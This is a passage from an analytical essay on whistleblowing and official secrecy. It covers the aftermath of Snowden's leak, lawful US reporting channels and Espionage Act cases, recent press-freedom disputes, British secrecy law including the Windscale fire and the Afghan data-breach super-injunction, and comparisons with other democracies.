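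The committee did not interview Snowden or his co-workers, to avoid interfering with a possible trial. It relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with them, so it could easily have missed an informal conversation. One co-worker remembered him saying that the government had overreached on surveillance. But no record of a formal complaint has become public, and an agency accused of ignoring one would have had trouble hiding it from Congress.

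A complaint might not have achieved anything. The committee argued that Snowden could have come to it, but it had known about the telephone programme for years. It also conceded that the whistleblower statute did not expressly forbid reprisals, though it thought a Defense Department regulation would have protected him. Internal channels work best when the people in charge don't know about a problem. In this case they had approved the programme, so Snowden would have been asking them to reverse their own decision.

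### What happened after the disclosure

The oversight board could not review the programme earlier because it had no members from January 2008 until August 2012. Its chairman took office a week before the first *Guardian* story. Senators then asked the board to investigate, and it published its findings on 23 January 2014. All five members could see classified material. Three concluded that Section 215 did not authorize the programme and two disagreed, according to press reports collected in PogoWasRight's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board report says NSA bulk metadata collection*.

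Intelligence officials had credited the NSA's surveillance programmes with 54 counterterrorism successes, twelve of which involved the telephone records. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board examined those twelve and found none in which the records had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. In one case they had arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect, who had sent money abroad and was not planning an attack. In five, they had helped to show that a suspect or plot overseas had no American connection. That saved investigators time, but the board doubted that it justified collecting everyone's records.

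President Obama cut the searches from three hops to two but kept the programme. Common Dreams (2015) reported that a year later the board still listed its recommendation to end the programme as "Not implemented".

The leak had meanwhile given the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) standing to sue, because the first document the *Guardian* published was a court order to a Verizon company and the ACLU was one of its customers. On 7 May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled in the ACLU's favour. Judge Gerard Lynch, in *ACLU et al v Clapper*, wrote for a unanimous panel that the programme "exceeds the scope of what Congress has authorized". He called the government's idea of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted", according to The Intercept's *Appellate Court Rules NSA's Bulk Collection Phone Records Illegal* (2015). The judges did not decide whether the programme was constitutional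 or order it to stop.

Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June, which forced Congress to act. The USA FREEDOM Act became law the next day, and bulk collection under Section 215 ended that November. The telephone companies kept the records, and the government needed the court's approval to obtain those within two hops of a specific number. The act also let the court appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government in important cases, and required officials to review significant rulings for release. By early 2019 the NSA had stopped using the narrower telephone programme too, after technical problems had led it to collect records it had no right to.

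The last major ruling came on 2 September 2020, more than seven years after the leak. It concerned Basaaly Moalin, the San Diego taxi driver whom the telephone records had arguably helped to identify. A jury had convicted him and three others over $10,900 sent to a Somali terrorist group. Another appeals court held that the collection had broken the law and might have violated the Constitution, but it upheld the convictions because the records had not tainted the evidence at trial, according to Justia's *United States v. Moalin* (2020). The judges had read the classified file and wrote that any different impression officials may have given the public of the programme's role did not match it, so the government had overstated even its best example.

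### What the disclosures cost

Snowden took far more than evidence about telephone records. The House Intelligence Committee counted about 1.5 million documents and said the vast majority had nothing to do with Americans' privacy. He used automated tools to download whatever they found on internal networks. He also searched colleagues' personal drives and obtained some co-workers' login credentials. In Hong Kong, he told a newspaper about NSA hacking of targets there and in mainland China, the kind of foreign espionage the agency exists to do.

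The House Intelligence Committee said that the United States had lost intelligence sources that had saved lives because of the disclosures, and that repairing the damage would eventually cost billions of dollars. Members of both parties adopted the report unanimously. Most of the supporting detail is still secret, so outsiders cannot check the claims. The clearest figure comes from the Defense Department, which reviewed all the documents, assuming the worst about who held them, and identified 13 high-risk issues. According to the committee's report, eight concerned military capabilities and would endanger American troops "if the Russian or Chinese governments have access to this information". The committee also alleged that Snowden had been in contact with Russian intelligence since reaching Moscow. He denies giving Russia any documents, and the published evidence does not settle the question.

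The report has weaknesses beyond the redactions. An article in Common Dreams (2016) called the report's summary "aggressively dishonest" and one-sided. For example, the summary accused Snowden of lying about having a high-school equivalency credential, but a footnote in the full report mentions an associate who claimed to have seen official records of it.

Officials had also predicted grave harm from the Pentagon Papers, and Griswold later admitted that he had seen no trace of it. Snowden's files were much riskier because they described current operations. Journalists limited the exposure by publishing or referring to less than 0.1 percent of the documents as of August 2016, although foreign spies may have obtained others. The order that exposed the telephone programme was only a few pages long, so Snowden could have revealed the programme without copying files on military capabilities. The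 public benefit of that first disclosure does little to justify taking the rest.

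## What can US insiders and reporters lawfully do today?

A 2012 directive from President Obama gave intelligence employees their first specific protections against reprisals, according to the Congressional Research Service (2018). Intelligence contractors still had little legal protection when Snowden, a contractor, went to the press in 2013. Congress has since strengthened the formal rules, putting the employee protections into law in 2014 and extending them to contractors in 2018. Someone with a security clearance who sees a danger now has four lawful ways to report it, all inside the government.

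In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an NSA contractor tests a tool for breaking into the control systems of foreign power plants. She finds that the tool can spread by itself and fears that, if it escaped, it could shut down pumps at American waterworks. The programme is legal. The agency's leaders know about the risk, consider it small and have approved the tool.

| Route | Who may use it | What it covers | Who can stop it |
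| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervisor | Any employee or contractor | Anything the supervisor is cleared to hear | The supervisor, or whoever approved the programme |
| Inspector general | The agency's employees and contractors | Lawbreaking, waste, mismanagement, abuse of authority, specific public dangers | The inspector general, by declining the case; in some cases the head of the agency or department |
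| "Urgent concern" procedure | Current and former intelligence employees and contractors | Serious problems in an intelligence activity, false statements to Congress, reprisals | The inspector general, by finding the complaint not credible; the agency head, by delay |
| Intelligence committees | The same people | The same subjects | The agency head, by withholding security instructions; the committee, by doing nothing |

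### From the supervisor to Congress

The engineer's supervisor could fix an oversight quickly, but here the supervisor would have to tell the agency's leaders that they had made a bad decision. An inspector general, who investigates an agency from within, is more independent but can only recommend changes. The Secretary of Defense, who oversees the NSA, can also block some inspector general investigations on national security grounds, provided he tells Congress.

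The urgent-concern procedure dates from the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. According to a House report on the bill, employees needed a way to reach Congress that kept classified information safe. The statute, as posted on congress.wiki, covers employees and contractors of the NSA and three other defence intelligence agencies, including former ones if the complaint concerns their time there. The engineer would write to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If it does, the agency head has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees.

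An official can break this chain, as happened in 2019. An intelligence officer complained about President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine, and the intelligence community's inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it from Congress after Justice Department lawyers advised that it did not concern an intelligence activity. Congress received the complaint weeks late, after the dispute had become public. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April. *Strengthening Protections for Intelligence Community Whistleblowers*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO, blamed the lawyers' opinion for a "chilling impact" on congressional oversight. Congress has since given inspectors general the authority to decide what counts as urgent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community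 Whistleblower Provisions*.

The agency head still has some control over how a complaint reaches Congress. If the inspector general finds a complaint not credible, the employee may take it directly to the intelligence committees, but must first get instructions from the agency head on how to do so securely. In May 2025, an official filed a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence. The acting inspector general found the allegation against her not credible. The procedure is meant to take three weeks, but the complaint did not reach congressional leaders until February 2026, about nine months after it was filed. Gabbard denied wrongdoing and said nobody had told her until December that she needed to issue instructions.

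### Protection against reprisal

An employer may not dismiss or demote the engineer, or revoke her clearance, because she used one of these routes. If it does, she can complain to an inspector general, but she cannot take the matter to a jury. If the complaint fails, she can ask a panel of three inspectors general from other agencies to review the case. The panel recommends a remedy, and the agency head decides. For a wrongly revoked clearance, the law allows compensation of up to $300,000.

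The clearance matters most, because without it she can't do her job or take a similar one elsewhere. The Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that the board hearing federal employment appeals could not second-guess a decision to deny a clearance, and courts have generally declined to review such decisions since. An agency can also defend itself by showing that it would have revoked the clearance anyway. That may not be hard, since security officers can consider debts, drinking and foreign friends.

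### A danger that breaks no law

The engineer's larger problem is that nobody has done anything illegal. The law also protects reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but her warning may not qualify. When courts apply the same phrase to ordinary civil servants, they consider how likely the harm is, how soon it would come and how bad it would be. She can show that the harm would be bad, but she cannot say when the tool might escape or show that it probably will.

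The urgent-concern procedure excludes differences of opinion about public policy, and the reprisal protections have a similar limit. Her managers could reasonably say that she only disagrees with them about how much risk is acceptable. Governments must be able to make risky decisions without treating every dissenter as a whistleblower, but the dangers that most need outside scrutiny are often ones that leaders have considered and accepted. Franck and his colleagues would have faced the same difficulty in 1945, because using the atomic bomb was a policy decision for the president.

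An insider can sometimes get around this by reporting a different problem, as the NSA insiders did in 2002 when they reported waste. If the engineer's managers had told Congress that the tool could not spread, she could report that as a false statement. If they had been honest, she would have to persuade an inspector general that a lawful risk was a "serious problem" in an intelligence activity. That wording might cover the risk, but she would be relying on one official's interpretation.

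### How well do the channels work?

The most useful figures come from a 2020 GAO study of six intelligence inspectors general. Their offices had received 5,794 complaints in two years and opened 960 investigations, about one for every six complaints. By August 2019 they had closed 873 of these, in an average of 113 to 410 days depending on the office. The other 87 had been open for an average of 589 days. These numbers include minor matters such as false timesheets, so a low rate of investigation doesn't by itself show failure. The delays are more worrying than the low rate for anyone reporting a danger that could soon do harm.

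Findings of reprisal are much rarer. In 2018 the Daily Beast described an unfinished internal review of 190 reprisal complaints at six intelligence agencies. The agencies had sided with the whistleblower once, and that case took 742 days. Many of the other complaints may have been unfounded, since people facing dismissal for good reasons sometimes claim retaliation. Even so, an employee deciding whether to speak up would find little encouragement in that record.

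Neither set of figures measures how often a complaint averted a danger. Most successes would stay classified, so the public record probably makes the channels look worse than they are.

Inspectors general also have less job security than they did. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Defense Department's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. Judge Ana Reyes ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful, but she did not reinstate anyone because the president could give notice and dismiss them again. The same month Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced changes to his department's complaint system and promised "no more anonymous complaints". He argued that frivolous accusations were ruining careers. They can, but a rule against anonymity also deters people with serious complaints who expect retaliation.

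### The Espionage Act outside those channels

If all this fails and the engineer calls a reporter, prosecutors will probably turn to the Espionage Act. Its name is misleading. As the lawyer Thomas Durkin (2023), in *Trump faces Espionage Act charges, which covers a lot more than spying*, points out, spy cases are rare, and the act more often applies to people who gather, keep or pass on sensitive information without permission. To convict her, prosecutors would have to prove that:

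- the information related to the national defence, which courts take to mean that the government kept it closely held and that disclosure could do damage;
- she passed it to someone not entitled to receive it;
- she acted wilfully, meaning that she knew she was breaking the law;
- she had reason to believe it could injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

Courts have applied the fourth requirement to information shared orally but not to documents, so handing over a memo can be easier to prosecute than describing it. Prosecutors do not have to show that the defendant wanted to cause harm or that any harm followed. Each count carries up to ten years in prison.

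US law has no public-interest defence for leakers, though some other democracies have versions of one. Judges generally keep evidence about a leaker's motives from the jury, because motive is not part of the offence. Those motives might affect only the sentence. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler has proposed a defence for leakers who expose serious lawbreaking or systemic error and take care to limit the harm, but Congress has not adopted one.

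Actual sentences vary widely:

- Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, sent a news site one report on Russian attempts to hack a voting-software supplier and local election officials. She received 63 months in 2018.
- Daniel Hale, a former Air Force analyst, gave a reporter documents about drone strikes, including how often they killed people other than the intended target. He received 45 months in 2021.
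- David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, gave notebooks containing highly classified information to his biographer, with whom he was having an affair. He pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour in 2015 and received probation and a $100,000 fine.

The report Winner leaked came closest to an early warning, because the officials under attack ran elections and most had no clearance. Petraeus's disclosure warned nobody. His biographer published none of the classified material, which partly explains his lighter sentence, but Petraeus could also afford excellent lawyers and had powerful friends.

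### A promise for life

The engineer could instead resign and write about the danger. Her nondisclosure agreement would still bind her, because the duty to protect classified information lasts for life. Many intelligence employees must also submit anything they write about their work to their agency before showing it to a publisher, a requirement called prepublication review.

The leading case is *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a CIA analyst in Saigon, wrote a book about the chaotic American evacuation in 1975, in which the agency left behind many Vietnamese who had worked for it. He published it without submitting it for review. The government did not claim the book contained secrets. The Supreme Court nevertheless ruled 6–3, without hearing oral argument, that Snepp had broken his duty of trust. He had to hand over everything he earned from the book and submit future manuscripts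 for review.

Nine years earlier, the Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, but Snepp had agreed to the review when he joined the CIA. By that reasoning, an employment contract can give the government a power over its staff that it could not get against a newspaper.

Prepublication review can help honest authors, who may not know which details are still sensitive. Reviewers are allowed to remove only classified material. But the process works badly for warnings, because it can take months and the agency under criticism does the reviewing. In 2021 a federal appeals court rejected a challenge by five former officials who argued that the system was too vague and gave reviewers too much discretion.

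### Why officials used to tolerate leaks

Until recently, the government rarely used these laws to prosecute suspected leakers. The abstract reproduced in beSpacific's *The Leaky Leviathan* reports fewer than a dozen criminal cases against them in American history up to 2013. Between 2005 and 2009, agencies reported 183 leaks to the Justice Department, but the FBI opened only 26 investigations and identified 14 suspects.

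*The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen, 2013) argued that this leniency served officials' own interests. The White House often gives reporters classified information while hiding that it is the source, a practice Pozen calls planting. A planted story is useful because readers think it might be a real leak. If the government punished every real leak, readers could tell that an unpunished story was planted, and planting would stop working. Senior officials also want to keep leaking to win arguments with one another. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) quotes Pozen's conclusion that key officials "share overlapping interests in maintaining a permissive culture".

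The political scientist Rahul Sagar (2013) replied that governments had tolerated leaks mostly because they had to. Leakers were hard to identify, the law made trials difficult and the public disliked attacks on the press.

Later events fit Sagar's explanation better than Pozen's. Prosecutions rose as computers made leakers easier to find. The American Constitution Society (2017) quotes an estimate that the Obama administration "prosecuted more leakers of classified information than all previous administrations combined". In 2026, prosecutors have charged at least four people over alleged disclosures to reporters.

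One of them is Ian Brinksman, a CIA contractor accused of leaking to a journalist he was dating. The FBI arrested him on 23 October. According to the FBI's affidavit, as described in the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist*, database logs showed who had opened five classified reports, and network records showed that at most six people at his workplace had visited the journalist's page. Investigators said only Brinksman had opened all five reports and read all five matching articles. In 1971, an investigator would have had to interview everyone with access. A judge has released Brinksman until his trial, over the government's objection. In *CIA Contractor Facing Espionage Act Charge Is Out On Bail*, Gosztola (2026) calls the release a rare development.

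Pozen's argument still helps to explain who escapes punishment. Officials continue to brief reporters anonymously, and nobody expects prosecutors to pursue them all. The case against James Comey, the former FBI director and a prominent opponent of the president, suggests that political favour can matter too. In October 2026 prosecutors charged him over a leak to the *New York Times* ten years earlier. His lawyers say that someone else spoke to the reporter and that two earlier investigations found no grounds for charges, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Former FBI director charged with leaking defense information*. Comey has asked the court to dismiss the case.

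The old tolerance gave an insider like the engineer an informal outlet but no legal right to protection, and it now looks unreliable for anyone without powerful friends.

### Reporters since 2025

A reporter who publishes an insider's story takes less legal risk than the insider does. The government has never convicted a traditional journalist under the Espionage Act for publishing secrets, although Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, pleaded guilty to conspiracy under the act in 2024. When investigators pursue reporters, they are usually trying to identify their sources, and Congress has not passed a shield law letting reporters refuse to name them.

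In 2021 Attorney General Merrick Garland barred federal prosecutors, with narrow exceptions, from seizing the records of journalists doing their jobs. Attorney General Pam Bondi withdrew that policy in April 2025, saying that leaks were undermining the government. Prosecutors may again use subpoenas and search warrants against reporters if senior officials approve.

On 14 January 2026 FBI agents investigating a Pentagon contractor searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter to whom he had allegedly leaked, and took her devices. The Privacy Protection Act of 1980 severely limits such searches, but the government had not mentioned it when applying for the warrant. Magistrate Judge William Porter wrote that the omission had "seriously undermined" his confidence in the government, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker (2026). On 24 February he ruled that he would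 examine the devices himself. He wrote that letting the Justice Department examine them would leave the "government's fox in charge of the Washington Post's henhouse", as quoted by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. But he refused to order the devices' immediate return, the Associated Press reported. The department appealed in March.

Prosecutors have had mixed results with subpoenas. In June they withdrew subpoenas to reporters at two newspapers who had challenged them in court (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ backtracks on exceedingly rare move against journalists*, 2026). In July, after admitting legal errors, they dropped subpoenas to three *New York Times* reporters over articles about the president's Qatari-donated aircraft (Sisak, Tucker and Neumeister, *Government withdraws subpoenas of 3 reporters for The New York Times*, 2026).

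Prosecutors are having more success against Matthew Cole, a freelancer who helped reveal a failed 2019 Navy SEAL mission in North Korea. The SEALs killed several unarmed North Koreans, and the public learned of the mission six years later. Prosecutors want Cole's testimony and two years of his notes. In July a magistrate judge recommended ordering him to comply, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Trump administration targets yet another journalist's sources*, and a district judge scheduled a hearing for 19 November. The Justice Department had already secretly obtained his phone records.

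The most important ruling came on 10 November, in a leak investigation that press reports have linked to the same story. A court had ordered LinkedIn to hand over 18 months of data on a group of journalists, who had worked on nearly 1,000 stories in that time. A federal appeals court unanimously found the order far too broad, because it would expose every confidential source the journalists had contacted on the site. The judges refused to cancel the order, but the lower court must now narrow it. Kunzelman (2026), in *Appeals court limits order for LinkedIn to disclose journalists' communications*, quotes Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson as saying "there is space under law for both" security and speech. The ruling protects sources unconnected with the investigation much more than it protects the source the government is looking for.

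The Pentagon has made it harder for reporters to meet sources. Under rules it issued in autumn 2025, reporters could lose their building passes for seeking information that officials had not authorized for release, even if it was unclassified. Most major news organizations gave up their passes rather than sign the rules. The *Times* sued, and in March 2026 a judge struck down key parts of the rules. The Pentagon then required an escort for every reporter in the building. The judge found the escort requirement likely unconstitutional too, according to the Associated Press' *Court deals blow to Trump administration in Pentagon press fight* (2026).

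On 16 July an appeals court voted two to one to leave the escort rule in place while the case continues, according to CBS News' *Appeals court keeps in place Pentagon's escort policy for reporters*. The Pentagon has an ordinary security interest in knowing who is in its building, but an official who wants to raise a concern with a reporter there must now do so in front of a government escort.

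## How do Britain and other democracies treat leaks?

British officials who leak secrets face up to two years in prison per offence, compared with ten under the US Espionage Act. Like American leakers, they cannot argue in their defence that the public needed to know. British courts are also more willing to stop the press from publishing. In September 2023 a judge banned everyone from reporting that the Ministry of Defence had lost control of a list of Afghans who feared the Taliban, or revealing the ban itself.

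### From the Official Secrets Act to the National Security Act

Parliament rushed through the Official Secrets Act of 1911 during a scare about German spies. Section 1 dealt with spying, while Section 2 made it a crime for an official to pass on any official information without authority, whether or not it was secret. Critics said this covered even the number of cups of tea drunk in a ministry canteen. Section 2's one exception was for information given to someone whom the official had a duty to tell "in the interest of the State".

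Clive Ponting, a Ministry of Defence official, relied on that exception in 1985. He had sent an MP two documents about the sinking of the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano* in the Falklands War because he believed ministers were misleading Parliament about it. The judge told the jury that the interest of the state meant the policy of the government of the day, which left Ponting almost no defence, but the jury acquitted him.

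Margaret Thatcher's government replaced section 2 with the Official Secrets Act of 1989. It covers fewer subjects, mainly intelligence, defence, foreign relations and crime. For most officials, prosecutors must prove that the disclosure did damage or was likely to. Current and former members of the intelligence services commit a crime by disclosing anything about their work, harmful or not. Journalists can also be guilty if they publish leaked material that they have reason to believe will do damage. The act dropped the words Ponting had relied on, and ministers refused to replace them with a public-interest defence.

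David Shayler, a former officer of the security service MI5, was prosecuted under the Official Secrets Act 1989 for giving documents to the *Mail on Sunday* in 1997. In *R v Shayler* (2002) the House of Lords, then the highest court, confirmed that he had no public-interest defence. The judges held that this was compatible with free expression because he could have gone to a staff counsellor, the police or a minister, or asked for permission to publish and challenged a refusal in court. They did not require evidence that any of these routes worked in practice. A jury later convicted Shayler, and the judge sentenced him to six months in prison.

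In early 2003 Katharine Gun, a translator at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, leaked an American email asking for British help in spying on United Nations delegations before an expected vote on invading Iraq. She admitted the leak, but her lawyers planned to argue that she had acted to save lives, and they asked for the government's legal advice on the war. Prosecutors dropped the case in February 2004, offering no evidence. Her leak is unusual in this history because it became public before the decision it concerned, about two and a half weeks before the invasion, though it did not stop the war.

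Ponting went free because a jury disobeyed the judge, and Gun because a trial would have been awkward for the government. An official deciding whether to speak up cannot count on either happening again.

Britain's National Security Act 2023 replaced the older spying laws. A person who discloses protected information can now get a life sentence if they act against the country's interests and either act for a foreign power or intend to benefit one. The act left the 1989 rules on leaks in place.

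### Voluntary notices

Much sensitive information stays out of British newspapers without prosecution. Since 1912 a committee of officials and media representatives has issued requests to editors, now called Defence and Security Media Advisory (DSMA) notices. Five standing notices ask editors to take advice before publishing details of military operations, weapons, intelligence methods, sensitive sites or people in sensitive jobs.

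Editors are free to ignore the advice, and following it does not protect them from prosecution. The system at least allows an argument, because editors know what worries the government and can publish the rest of the story. Readers, however, usually cannot tell what an editor has left out.

### The reform that Parliament left out

In 2015 the government asked the Law Commission, an independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, to examine the secrecy acts. Its first proposals, in 2017, alarmed the press. The Open Rights Group's *Law Commission Consultation on Protection of Official Data 2017* warned that maximum sentences could rise from two years to as many as 14. The commission thought the difficulties of a public-interest defence outweighed the benefits, but the Information Law and Policy Centre's *Any reform to the law on official secrets must provide robust protection* (2017)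 rejected that view.

Three years later the Law Commission (2020) changed its mind and recommended a public-interest defence for anyone charged under the 1989 act, including journalists. Both the subject and the manner of the disclosure would have to serve the public interest (The Independent, *Public interest defence must be created for leakers violating Official Secrets Act*). Under that test, a court could treat a leaker who hands a reporter a single revealing document differently from one who copies a whole server. The commission also proposed an independent statutory commissioner who would have to investigate wrongdoing reported by officials and members of the public.

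In exchange, public servants would have become easier to convict. Prosecutors would no longer have had to prove damage, and Parliament was to consider longer sentences for the worst leaks, according to Scottish Legal News' *Recommended spy laws include full defence to unauthorised disclosure*.

The 2023 act took up the commission's work on spying but included neither the defence nor the commissioner. Ministers had argued that a leaker can rarely judge all the consequences of a disclosure, and that the damage is done by the time a jury weighs the public interest. Both arguments have some force against the defence but are much weaker against the commissioner, who could have seen the whole file and investigated a complaint without publishing anything.

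### The Windscale fire

On 10 October 1957, workers at Windscale, on the north-west coast of England, found a fire in a reactor that made plutonium for British bombs. The reactor's graphite stored energy as neutrons struck it, which operators periodically released by heating the core. This time, they heated the core again when their instruments, which were not placed to find the hottest spots, suggested that it was cooling. Some of the fuel caught fire. Workers put out the fire with water the next day, after radioactive iodine and polonium had drifted across England.

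Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, suppressed the explanation of the Windscale fire, but the government did not hide the fire itself. Officials tested local milk, banned its sale within days and eventually extended the ban to about 200 square miles. This gave people living nearby the practical warning that families near Hanford and the Nevada test site never got.

Sir William Penney, who had led the development of the British bomb, finished an inquiry on 26 October. He found inadequate instruments, poor operating instructions and confused responsibilities. Macmillan had just been in Washington, where President Eisenhower agreed to ask Congress to let the two countries share nuclear secrets again. Macmillan feared that Congress would refuse if it read how the British had run their reactor, so he had the copies of Penney's report recalled and published a White Paper with an official summary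 on 8 November.

The summary did acknowledge problems with the instruments and weak organization, but it also blamed the staff's "faults of judgment". The men who had fought the fire at some personal risk could not defend themselves by citing the full report, in which Penney praised how they had dealt with it.

Congress changed the law in July 1958, as Macmillan had wanted. Penney's report became public in January 1988, under the rule that opened most government papers after thirty years. Before that, in the early 1980s, outsiders had to work out the importance of the polonium for themselves. Later studies estimated that the fallout may have caused as many as 240 cancers.

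The suppression probably did little harm to safety at Windscale, because the people in charge had the full report, further committees reorganized safety in the industry, and neither plutonium reactor ran again. It did more harm to public debate, because Britain was starting to build nuclear power stations and voters had to judge the industry without the best account of its worst accident.

### A list of Afghans

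On 22 February 2022, six months after the Taliban took Kabul, a British defence official emailed a spreadsheet to a trusted contact outside government. The official believed it held the names of 150 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain because of their work with British forces. It actually contained 33,345 lines of data on about 18,700 applicants and some of their relatives, according to *The Afghanistan Response Route* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog.

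The ministry learned of the mistake eighteen months later, on 14 August 2023, after someone posted details of ten people on Facebook. A woman who helps Afghans with their applications was one of the first to raise the alarm. She got no substantive reply in Britain, and caseworkers in Pakistan told her there was "no cause for concern", according to AfghanEvac's *The UK Afghan data breach report* (2026), which summarises a later parliamentary inquiry.

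Journalists found out almost at once, and the ministry asked the High Court for an injunction. On 1 September the judge went further than the ministry had requested and granted a super-injunction, which forbids people to disclose either the information or the order itself. It applied to the whole world and stopped reporters who were about to publish news of the breach. The reasoning was that the Taliban might not know the list existed, and that news of it would prompt them to look for it.

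While the injunction was in force, ministers created a secret resettlement scheme, the Afghanistan Response Route, for people on the list who were in most danger and did not qualify under other schemes. The first plan covered about 200 applicants and their families, and by October 2024 it had grown to about 3,000.

By July 2025 the ministry estimated that 7,355 people would come to Britain because of the breach, at a cost of about £850 million. It had already spent about £400 million of that. The National Audit Office could not get enough evidence to trust those figures. The ministry had mixed the scheme's costs with its other Afghan spending, it said, to comply with the injunction. Compensation will add to the cost.

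### What Parliament knew

The injunction did not bind Parliament, whose members can speak freely in its proceedings, as the court said in November 2023. Ministers still chose not to inform Parliament. In *Oral Statement on Afghan data breach*, delivered in July 2025, Defence Secretary John Healey explained that publicity would have made the Taliban more likely to get the list. A minister had briefed him in December 2023, when he was the opposition's defence spokesman, and served him with the injunction at the start of the meeting. His colleagues in the present Cabinet learned of it only after winning the July 2024 election, in which voters did not know the scheme existed.

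The specialist watchdogs did no better:

- The Intelligence and Security Committee, which routinely reads secret material, heard nothing until the injunction ended, according to the BBC's *Security committee launches inquiry into Afghan data leak*.
- One director at the National Audit Office learned that there was a secret matter involving a data breach, but not its size or cost. The ministry barred the director from telling anyone else in the office, as the Public Accounts Committee's *Afghan data breach* describes.
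- The data protection regulator knew of the breach but decided it could not run its own investigation, partly because much of the material was Secret or Top Secret.

The first two omissions are hard to defend. Cleared members of the intelligence committee could have questioned the risk assessment in private, and senior auditors could have checked the spending, without alerting the Taliban.

### Two judges' views of the same risk

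Chamberlain, the judge who supervised the order from October 2023, complained from the start of a "scrutiny vacuum" (*Ministry of Defence v Global Media and Entertainment Limited*, 2025). He also worried that people would suspect the government of using the courts for censorship (quoted in Public Law for Everyone, *The Afghan super-injunction case*, 2025). He nevertheless kept the order in place twice, to give the ministry time to get people out.

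In May 2024 he decided to end it. He thought secrecy was probably helping the Afghans whom Britain had agreed to relocate, though it might be endangering some of them. The much larger group who would get no help were probably worse off because of it. The ministry expected the Taliban to obtain the list sooner or later, and people who did not know they were on it could not move house or go into hiding. He thought it would be better for them to hear from the ministry than from a "knock on the door by the Taliban". He also objected in principle to secrecy about a programme that he understood would cost several billion pounds.

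The Court of Appeal reversed him on 26 July 2024. It reasoned that the Taliban might get the list if the order stayed, but would almost certainly get it if the order ended. It also thought public pressure would come too late to change government policy and save the people outside the scheme. This was a sensible conclusion if the ministry's assessment of the danger was right, but the judges had no independent way to check that assessment.

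In January 2025 Healey asked Paul Rimmer, a retired deputy head of Defence Intelligence, to review the policy. Rimmer reported in June that the Taliban already had plenty of other data on former officials, and that merely being on the list was unlikely to make someone a target. Chamberlain found that this "fundamentally" undermined the evidence for the order, and lifted the order at noon on 15 July 2025. A narrower injunction still protected the personal data.

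Disclosure therefore came almost three and a half years after the email and nearly two years after the ministry discovered it. The gagged journalists published nothing during that time.

### What the inquiries found

The Intelligence and Security Committee (2025) used its legal powers to demand the original intelligence assessments. The Public Accounts Committee reported in November 2025 that the ministry had known its spreadsheets were unsafe and had ignored earlier breaches.

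The Defence Committee published the fullest findings on 30 July 2026 in its report *Shifting heaven and earth?*. It called the breach a "foreseeable systemic failure" and said the injunction had made ordinary political accountability "largely impossible for nearly two years", as quoted in UK Defence Journal's *Afghan allies failed by years of delay and secrecy say MPs*. The committee accepted that a short period of secrecy might have been justified, but thought a review like Rimmer's should have happened much sooner. It wants published rules for any similar injunction in future, including regular reassessment, outside challenge and a minimum level of notice to Parliament. In *MoD Afghan data breach was a 'foreseeable systemic failure', MPs find* (Markson, 2026), the ministry said it was learning the lessons and had already made important reforms.

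Nobody has established whether the list led to any deaths. The headline of Tech Times' *UK MoD Afghan Data Breach* (2026) called 49 deaths "confirmed", but the article said only that academics had linked them to the breach. The Defence Committee found Rimmer's review coherent but refused to treat it as conclusive, because he worked in secret and could consult few people. The committee, working in public, heard from more witnesses who described continuing attacks on Afghans associated with Britain. So secrecy limited the evidence both for keeping the injunction and for ending it.

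The ministry waited until 15 July 2025, shortly before the public announcement, to notify most of the people on the list. It estimates that its message reached 96 percent of those affected, but the message did not say which of their details had leaked. Two weeks earlier, the main resettlement scheme had closed to new applicants.

### How other democracies compare

Four features of a country's law matter most to someone with a warning: whether officials may try to identify a reporter's source, whether the reporter can go to prison, whether the source can argue in court that the leak served the public interest, and whether an independent body will hear the concern before the source goes to the press.

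| Country | Source protection | Liability of journalists | Public-interest defence | Independent recipient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | Courts can order disclosure for reasons such as national security | Up to two years for damaging publication | None | No general one; a commissioner hears concerns about surveillance |
| Sweden | Constitutional ban on hunting for most sources | Usually only the responsible editor is liable; spying offences are an exception | Narrow, for one spying offence added in 2023 | Parliamentary Ombudsman |
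| Australia | Shield law that judges can override | Prison is possible | For journalists, but not for their sources | Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security |
| Canada | Shield law that judges can override | An Ontario court struck down the main leaking offence in 2006 | For people bound to secrecy, usually after they try official channels | National Security and Intelligence Review Agency |
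| Germany | Journalists may refuse to testify | Since 2012, publishing a leaked official secret does not by itself make them accomplices | None in general, but some unconstitutional secrets do not count as state secrets | Parliamentary Control Panel |

Sweden has the best-known protection for people who leak. Its constitution lets officials give information to the media for publication, forbids the authorities to look for the source in most cases, and makes it a crime for a journalist to name a source who wants to stay anonymous. But the protection does not cover spying or handing over secret documents. In 1973 two journalists, Jan Guillou and Peter Bratt, exposed a secret military intelligence agency that had watched Swedish left-wingers. A court sent both to prison for espionage, along with their source. Swedish law would therefore give someone who reported a dangerous weapons programme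 far less help than someone who reported a dangerous hospital.

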